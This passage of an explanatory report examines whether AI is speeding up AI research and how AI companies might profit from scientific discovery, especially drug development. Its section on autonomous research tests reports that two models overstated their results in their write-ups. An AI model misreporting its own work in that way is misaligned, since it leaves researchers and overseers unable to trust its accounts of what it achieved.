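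Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He calculates a capability return of 3.45.

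In 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates. The efficiency return was the lower one in 80% of the simulations, so the cost of AI labour looks like a tighter limit than the range of tasks AI can do.

That second finding is surprising, given how often AI systems still fail at open-ended research. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have clear answers, so they may make AI look more capable than it is on the rest of a researcher's work. The capability return could fall by about 70% and still be above 1, but it would fall further if some essential tasks got no easier for AI as its time horizon grew. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which many sceptics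 consider the main bottleneck.

### What Google and OpenAI have found

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model at the time, scored above that trend, and the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

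The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he was also explaining why new models were coming out faster. A company can release models more often without making more progress each year. AI's help may also have kept progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed, as it does in the table's first column. Or Kavukcuoglu may have a looser standard than his company's technical staff for what counts as a major factor.

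OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

loss = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's figures, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of them. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a later model that began producing major results in mathematics had about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

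Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The timing fits the surge in OpenAI's internal use of coding AI, but several other causes could explain the change.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had been stuck. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the company then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with more computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had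 described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

The earlier figures support this explanation. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. At METR's slow rate of 0.022 a year, the same drop would have taken more than three and a half years. OpenAI had therefore already made progress about as quickly as it has recently, at a time when AI could hardly help with the research. The factor of seven comes from comparing the recent pace with a period when progress had mostly stalled.

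How OpenAI measured the models may also have affected the results. It tested them on a small sample of its own code, so a model that had trained on more code could score better on it without predicting other text any better. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces, and Mowshowitz notes that the figures may not be adjusted for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

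Even a real drop in loss reflects only part of a model's progress, because companies train models further after pretraining, largely by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that when loss was held fixed, publicly downloadable reasoning models still improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall.

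Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note from 5 December on why OpenAI's loss broke with its earlier trend while two broader indexes of capability did not. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, but this is still a hypothesis. For now, OpenAI's figures are good evidence that pretraining has sped up, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the speedup or that overall progress is seven times as fast.

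### METR's visit to Anthropic

The closest outside look at this question comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

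Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. Anthropic may have pulled ahead, or its earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would then have sped up Anthropic's model development by a factor of about 1.6, much less than the fourfold gain that its engineers reported for themselves. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated a somewhat larger effect for individual researchers. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and according to METR's *Notes*, Kwa argued that this plausibly makes each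 researcher more than twice as productive.

The 80% figure is hard for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of what caused the acceleration.

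A new method can speed up AI progress for a while even if people invented it, and there is a precedent for this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies were also using more computing power to run their models and doing more training by reward.

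Informed readers drew different conclusions from METR's findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottlenecks and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but is less sure what would happen next. He argues that a doubling of speed without a serious shortage of computing power refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that such a shortage could still appear later.

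Anthropic published its own pretraining loss on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that this loss has also fallen over time, but cautions that it leaves out everything a model learns in later training.

### Can AI do the research by itself?

Company-wide figures mix the work of people and AI, so researchers have also tested what AI can do with little human help. The results of three of these tests seem to conflict.

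In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and the same coding agent ran the experiments in every attempt. Compared with the best expert attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much computing power for experiments to reach a comparable result, making it 2.3 times as efficient. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

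Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested two models on a harder problem, inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

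*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI agents on two questions from unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

| Test | What AI had to do | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | choose experiments and interpret them | best of 24 experts on each task | 2.3 times as efficient with computing power |
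| Epoch AI | invent a new training method | a recent human method | 15% and 2% of the gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | answer two open research questions | the original authors' judgement | both results rejected |

These results are compatible because the tests cover different parts of research. In TasteVal, the models received a worthwhile question and had to answer it with few experiments. In Epoch AI's test, the goal was clear and a computer could measure success, but the models had to come up with an unfamiliar idea. The agents in the third study also had to judge whether their answer was interesting and well supported, which no program could measure.

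Opus 5.5 was not one of the two models that scored 15% and 2%, so part of the difference may also be ordinary progress between versions. But a newer model probably wouldn't eliminate the difference entirely. In Epoch AI's November test of real work, newer models still reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

A company can benefit from AI that fails the second and third tests. Genewein and colleagues note that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. Suppose a human invention makes training 20% more efficient and an AI system finds only 15% of that gain, or 3%. Seven improvements of that size would together be worth more than the invention if they didn't overlap, but finding the same 3% again would add nothing. At a few thousand dollars each, seven separate improvements would be a bargain for a company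 that spends billions on computing.

The company's researchers can also do the parts that AI does badly. A person might choose the question, let AI select and run the experiments, and reject a weak conclusion before anyone acts on it. This division of work is consistent with the 88% of Google's code changes that still needed a person, and with METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast. Both companies can make large gains without AI that can replace a whole research team. But reaching the higher rates in the table without more people or chips would require AI to do more of the work of choosing questions and rejecting weak conclusions.

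## What could large technology companies do with AI that does research?

A technology company whose AI can do research could use it to build better AI, but it could also sell the system to other companies, develop drugs or materials itself, or ask for a share of what its customers discover. The largest technology companies have enough money to try all of these. The table shows what some large companies spent on R&D in 2025. The figures come from a ranking by the accounting firm EY, *Global spending on research and development continues to grow* (2026), except for BASF's, which is from the company's 2024 accounts.

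| Company | Main business | R&D spending, billions of euros |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | online retail, cloud computing | 96.2 |
| Alphabet | Google | 54.2 |
| Meta | social networks | 50.9 |
| Volkswagen | cars | 18.4 |
| Roche | drugs | 14.3 |
| Novartis | drugs | 9.9 |
| BASF | chemicals | about 2 |

Amazon's figure is too high because the company does not publish its R&D spending, so EY used Amazon's whole technology and infrastructure budget. But Alphabet alone spends almost four times as much as Roche. Company Financials' *Biggest R&D spenders among US companies* (2026), a list taken from official filings, puts Apple at $34.6 billion and Microsoft at $32.5 billion, each about twice the $15.8 billion spent by the drug company Merck.

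Most of this money pays for work on phones, advertising, cloud services and AI, so it doesn't show how much these companies would spend on chemistry or medicine. They could afford to spend a lot. Alphabet ended 2025 with more than $100 billion in cash and securities, enough to pay for research on Roche's scale for about six years. The AI companies' computing power is also growing fast. OpenAI's went from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, according to its finance chief (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). But none of these companies has a drug company's records of failed experiments, experience of running trials or sales staff.

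### Selling research tools

Selling tools is the least risky option, and all the leading AI companies have taken it. Google's Gemini for Science combines Co-Scientist and AlphaEvolve with a program that organises scientific papers and links to more than 30 biological databases. Its first business customers include BASF and Bayer Crop Science, according to Hiner's *Google's AI science tools could fuel breakthroughs*. Microsoft sells Discovery, the system it used to look for a coolant. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Science, a workspace that connects its models to scientific databases and software.

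OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug research, in April. Its customers include Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher, according to *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* (Buntz, 2026). *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (Wallstreetcn, 2026) gives the model's price as $5 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $25 per million output tokens. On OpenAI's own test of medicinal chemistry, the June version scored 27.5%, while the general model GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%. The gap is small, so customers may be paying as much for the connected databases and tools as for better performance in chemistry.

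Early users of Claude Science liked it but did not trust it completely. Mackenzie interviewed three scientists for *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, at least two of whom had early access from Anthropic. Stephen Francis, who studies brain cancer, said that it often suggested the three further analyses he already had in mind and a couple he had not thought of. But its safeguards against biological weapons blocked some of his team's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute found that it wrote literature reviews much faster than people could and recorded where each fact came from. It also made occasional mistakes, could not read papers behind paywalls, and was poor at judging a paper's quality. All three scientists intend to keep using it.

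Other scientists hope for much more. In *Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help speed up drug discovery* (Northeastern Global News, 2026), Jared Auclair says that AI in skilled hands could cut drug development from 10–15 years to 2–5. The clinical stage alone typically takes about eight years, so an AI research assistant could not do this without much shorter trials.

OpenAI has started to sell tools for that later part too. In October it bought Orchestra Bio, whose agents monitor studies, track timelines and look for likely delays (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). Rentosertib spent years between trials, so a tool that shortened such gaps might save more time than another tool for designing molecules.

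AI suppliers will have trouble charging high prices if customers can switch between them. The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk works with OpenAI, and in September it also adopted Claude Science (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*).

### Developing drugs

Alphabet has gone furthest into another industry, in its case drug design. In 2021 it founded Isomorphic Labs, a London company led by Demis Hassabis, who also runs Google DeepMind. Isomorphic's software predicts how molecules fit together, as AlphaFold does, and also how tightly a possible drug will bind to its target. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the total from the company's three funding rounds at $7.7 billion. Outside investors led the latest round, and Alphabet took part.

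Isomorphic develops some drugs itself and designs others for partners. In January 2024 it announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis for $82.5 million upfront and up to $2.9 billion more if the research succeeds. It added MSD (known as Merck in North America) as a partner in November 2026. Robinson (2026), in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*, explains that Isomorphic will supply predictions and designs for one cancer target, while MSD will contribute selected private data and its knowledge of drug discovery. An automated news summary, AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), adds that MSD will develop and sell any drug, and that Isomorphic will receive upfront and milestone payments as well as royalties.

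So far investors have put about 90 times as much into Isomorphic as Lilly and Novartis paid at the start. Isomorphic has not yet shown that its designs work in patients. It aimed to begin human trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. In its 17 November funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported good preclinical results and was still preparing for its first trials.

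Anthropic came to drug development later and started by buying small companies. In April 2026 it reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, whose team included former Genentech computational biologists. Its next purchase, in July, was Mithril Medicine (Ellis-Taitt, *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, 2026). Mithril had one employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger, and was working on treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs*, 2026).

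*Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, a Chinese news report by 龙, gives the fullest account of Tranbarger's work. He used Claude to manage contracts, deliveries and experiments with 11 outside laboratories, and took one treatment from an idea to encouraging early results in mice in less than 18 months. Anthropic expects human trials to start in late 2028 at the earliest. This is impressive for one person, but most treatments that work in mice fail in people.

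Anthropic also works with six other organisations on their own projects. At one of them, the drug company Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and 7 they had missed, and cut the reviewers' time from over 25 hours to under 3. Enveda benefits from this whether or not its drugs work, whereas Anthropic would have to wait many years for a profit from a drug of its own.

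### Taking a share of discoveries

A company could also supply AI cheaply and take a share of whatever its customers discover. In January 2026 Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote that as AI moves into scientific research and drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". (IP is intellectual property, such as patents.) In an OpenAI podcast quoted in 1001rss' *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*, she gave the example of a drug company that licenses the technology, makes a breakthrough and pays OpenAI a share of the drug's sales.

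Some scientists took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of anything they discovered with ChatGPT. Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that any such deal would be a special agreement with a large organisation and would not affect individual users (The Decoder, *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*). In February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might cover a drug company's AI costs in return for a royalty, but had no such partnerships yet (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery*, 2026).

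OpenAI does not appear to have announced one since. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that some large customers pay only when OpenAI's AI completes a task, but these are tasks like answering customer support questions. OpenAI and the company paying it can both see within minutes whether a support question has been answered, whereas a drug's success takes ten years to establish and has many causes.

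Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, compares the proposal to giving Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in exchange for part of his next book's income. He argues that trials hold medicine back more than discovery does, and that AI-designed drugs are no more likely to win approval than others. Too few AI-designed drugs have finished phase 2 to know whether the second claim is true. Drug companies often pay royalties for discoveries, and MSD has reportedly agreed to pay them to Isomorphic. But Isomorphic supplies particular molecules that MSD could not simply get elsewhere. The comparison with Word is fairer for a general language model that has several close competitors.

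### Working with governments

The largest US government project of this kind is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order instructs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories with AI models and automated laboratories. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic describes itself as a core partner in what it calls a multi-billion-dollar initiative. The national laboratories are also among the first users of Google's Gemini for Science.

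The companies probably want more than the fees. The laboratories have particle accelerators, powerful X-ray sources and decades of measurements that no technology company owns. The government gets models it could not easily build itself.

The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years, which would take growth of about 7% a year. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity has been falling by about 5% a year, so this would be a large reversal. The department could easily claim success by choosing another measure, such as the number of papers or simulations.

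### Keeping the best models inside

A company might not sell its strongest models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer think their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back.

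The employees are concerned about safety, but keeping models internal would also have commercial effects. The developer could do its own AI research, and perhaps develop drugs or materials, with a better system than its customers have. In OpenAI's protein design tests, its strongest internal model already did much better than GPT-6.2, the model it sells.

But a developer that holds a model back gives up sales and learns less from customers about where the model fails, and a competitor may soon sell something equally good. It can compromise by giving the model to selected customers. 龙 describes an Anthropic programme that gives approved organisations its strongest models with looser restrictions on biology. The programme might solve Francis's problem with herpesviruses, but it also lets the AI company decide which laboratories have the best tools.

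### Why not use it instead of selling it?

A company whose AI system can make valuable discoveries may still choose to rent it out for a few dollars per million tokens. The economist David Teece gave the best-known explanation of this kind of choice in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). To make money from an invention, an inventor usually needs other things, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service, which Teece called complementary assets. If competitors can imitate the invention and these assets are scarce, their owners get most of the profit.

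One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and support to use such a complicated machine, and EMI had little experience providing them. General Electric already sold equipment to hospitals. Within about eight years of the launch, EMI had left the business, even though one of its engineers won a Nobel Prize for the invention.

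A Chinese analysis, 袁心玥's *AI大厂进军医药，但资本市场等不了十年* (2026), applies much the same argument to AI. It expects large drug companies to gain the most, because they have laboratories, unpublished data on failures and experience of getting drugs through trials, and can buy AI from several suppliers at once. It cites AstraZeneca's deal with the Chinese drugmaker CSPC as an example of how discovery earns little at first. The deal is potentially worth $5.33 billion, but the upfront payment was $110 million, or 2% of the total.

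This argument is weaker if a newcomer can rent the missing assets. Tranbarger hired 11 laboratories, and other contractors run clinical trials for drug companies of every size. A technology company with enough cash could also buy the assets. Edward Kliphuis, an investor quoted by Ellis-Taitt, expects a leading AI company to buy a whole drug company in 2027. But Teece's argument can still hold when the assets are available, because if they are scarcer than good AI models, their owners can charge a price that takes most of the profit.

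Selling individual discoveries is hard for a reason the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until she knows it, and by then she has it without paying. Suppose an AI company finds that blocking a certain protein would stop a disease. If it names the protein, a drug company can start work on it immediately, but if it doesn't, the drug company has no reason to pay much. Patents solve this problem for a specific molecule, but the knowledge that a protein matters is much harder to patent. Selling access to the AI system avoids the problem, because customers can try it on their own questions first.

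Customers who use a technology company's research AI have to reveal information to it. A drug company's questions show which diseases and proteins interest it, and the answers are better if it also supplies its private data. This is awkward when the supplier also develops drugs. Anthropic and OpenAI promise business customers that they won't train models on their data by default, but a customer can't easily verify this, and competitors could learn something from the questions alone. MSD is giving Isomorphic only selected datasets. One scientist told Northeastern Global News that they plan to try Claude Science only once a university subscription provides better data protection.

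However, in a survey of 150 laboratory scientists reported by Buntz, 45% used public AI tools through personal accounts, so companies may already be giving away information that their lawyers would rather protect. Still, each drug that an AI company develops gives its customers another reason to choose a supplier that does not compete with them.

### One drug candidate, three ways to earn from it

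This example uses invented numbers to show how much money is at stake. Suppose an AI system designs a drug that is ready for phase 1 trials and has an average chance of approval, about 8%. If regulators approve it after nine years, it brings in $1 billion a year in sales for ten years, and 60% of that is left after production and sales costs. Phase 1 costs $10 million now, phase 2 costs $40 million in two years, and phase 3 costs $250 million in five years. Each phase happens only if the drug passes the one before. Future costs and income are discounted at 10% a year.

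At that rate, $1 a year for ten years, with the first payment in ten years' time, is worth $2.61 today. The average value of the sales today is therefore

0.0796 × $1 billion × 2.61 = $207 million

The average cost of the trials, using the pass rates given earlier (52% for phase 1 and 29% for phase 2), is

$10 million + 0.52 × $40 million / 1.1² + 0.151 × $250 million / 1.1⁵ = $51 million

The tool fee is $100,000, which is what a customer would pay at GPT-Rosalind's prices if the project used 10 billion input tokens and 2 billion output tokens. The royalty is 3% of sales. The table excludes the AI company's own computing costs.

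| Arrangement | AI company's result if the drug fails | AI company's result if the drug succeeds | Average value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fee | earns $100,000 | earns $100,000 | $0.1 million |
| 3% royalty | earns nothing | earns $30 million a year | $6 million |
| In-house, with normal sales | loses $10 million to $300 million | earns $600 million a year after trials | $74 million |
| In-house, with half the sales | loses $10 million to $300 million | earns $300 million a year after trials | $12 million |

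Developing the drug is worth far more on average than renting out the tool, but it loses money 92% of the time. A company with 20 such drugs would have an 81% chance of at least one approval and would spend an average of about $1.4 billion on trials, which Alphabet could easily afford but few start-ups could.

The last two rows differ only in how well the company sells the drug, which is Teece's point. An inexperienced company that sold less than about $410 million of the drug a year would have done better not to pursue it. The tool fee is small for a single project, but a company could collect it from thousands of projects at once.

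Royalties are hard to agree on because an improvement big enough to justify one can still be too small to confirm. The customer would gain from paying a 3% royalty instead of $100,000 if the AI raised the chance of approval from 8.0% to just 8.4% without making the trials more expensive, but confirming that improvement would take roughly 70,000 drugs from each source. A drug company that can't tell whether it is getting the improvement will probably prefer the cheap tool, unless the supplier offers a molecule that nobody else has.

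### Who owns an invention made with AI?

All these arrangements depend on someone being able to own the result. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its earlier rules with *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. Only a person can be an inventor, and she must meet the traditional test of conception, which requires having formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

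The office's 2024 guidance used a test that courts developed for joint inventors to decide whether a person had made a significant contribution to each claim. The new guidance drops that test for one person working with AI, since the AI can't be a joint inventor. If two or more people work together with AI, the test still determines which of them are inventors.

A chemist who chooses a target, asks an AI system for molecules, and then changes one until it works probably meets the standard for inventorship. It is much less clear that she does if she only types in the name of a disease and the system returns a finished drug, because her idea was to treat the disease, not the molecule itself. The guidance has no simple rule for such cases, and a US patent on a molecule that no person conceived could be invalid, so companies have good reason to record what their scientists contributed.

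This rule might be most restrictive for the most capable AI systems, because they leave the least for people to do. Drug companies have some protection even without a patent. The FDA usually waits at least five years after approving a new small-molecule drug before it approves a generic copy, and 12 years for copies of biological drugs such as antibodies. A new battery material has no such protection, so its inventor might keep the recipe secret instead.

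The guidance also means that an AI company can't become a joint inventor just because its model suggested the answer. It gets a share only if a contract says so, or if its own employees helped conceive the invention. The same issue arises in the Genesis Mission, whose executive order calls for clear policies on who owns the results of AI-directed experiments.

### Will the largest companies pull further ahead?

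Corporate research is already concentrated. The 2,000 companies that invest most in R&D put €1,446 billion into it in 2024, according to the European Commission's scoreboard, and software and computer hardware accounted for 47% of that. Boast AI, which sells software for R&D tax claims, reports from the same data that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple made up about 15% of the total, double their share a decade earlier.

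AI could increase this concentration. The largest companies can buy the most computing power, train their own models and keep the best ones for themselves, and large drug companies have the most private data to combine with these models. Ilancheran finds in *The 2026 Pharma R&D AI Sourcing Map* that the suppliers of AI to drug companies are consolidating too. Some small companies are already avoiding direct competition. Ryan Kosai of the start-up Potato told Buntz that the company works on running physical experiments, as far as possible from writing text, "so we don't get run over by a frontier AI lab."

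But R&D spending measures what companies put into research, and much of the recent increase pays for AI itself, so the spending doesn't show that other companies are discovering less. Acharya and colleagues found that larger companies gained no more than smaller ones from earlier machine-learning tools.

Cheap AI also lets small teams do work that used to require a department. Yossi Matias, who runs Google Research, told Hiner that even graduate students can now have "their own virtual lab". The $100,000 tool fee in the example is less than many companies pay one scientist. The investment firm The Column Group is setting up a drug company, Pleiades, that will use Claude to run more projects with a small team. Mithril shows that one person can now get as far as a mouse experiment, although a single case can't show how many others tried and failed.

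These effects can occur together because they concern different stages. AI lowers the cost of finding a promising drug much more than the cost of testing and selling it, so many more small companies may have a drug worth testing, but they will still need someone to pay for a $250 million trial. Drug start-ups have long sold their best projects to large companies for this reason. If many more start-ups have good candidates to sell and the number of buyers stays the same, each may get a lower price. Anthropic now owns Mithril.
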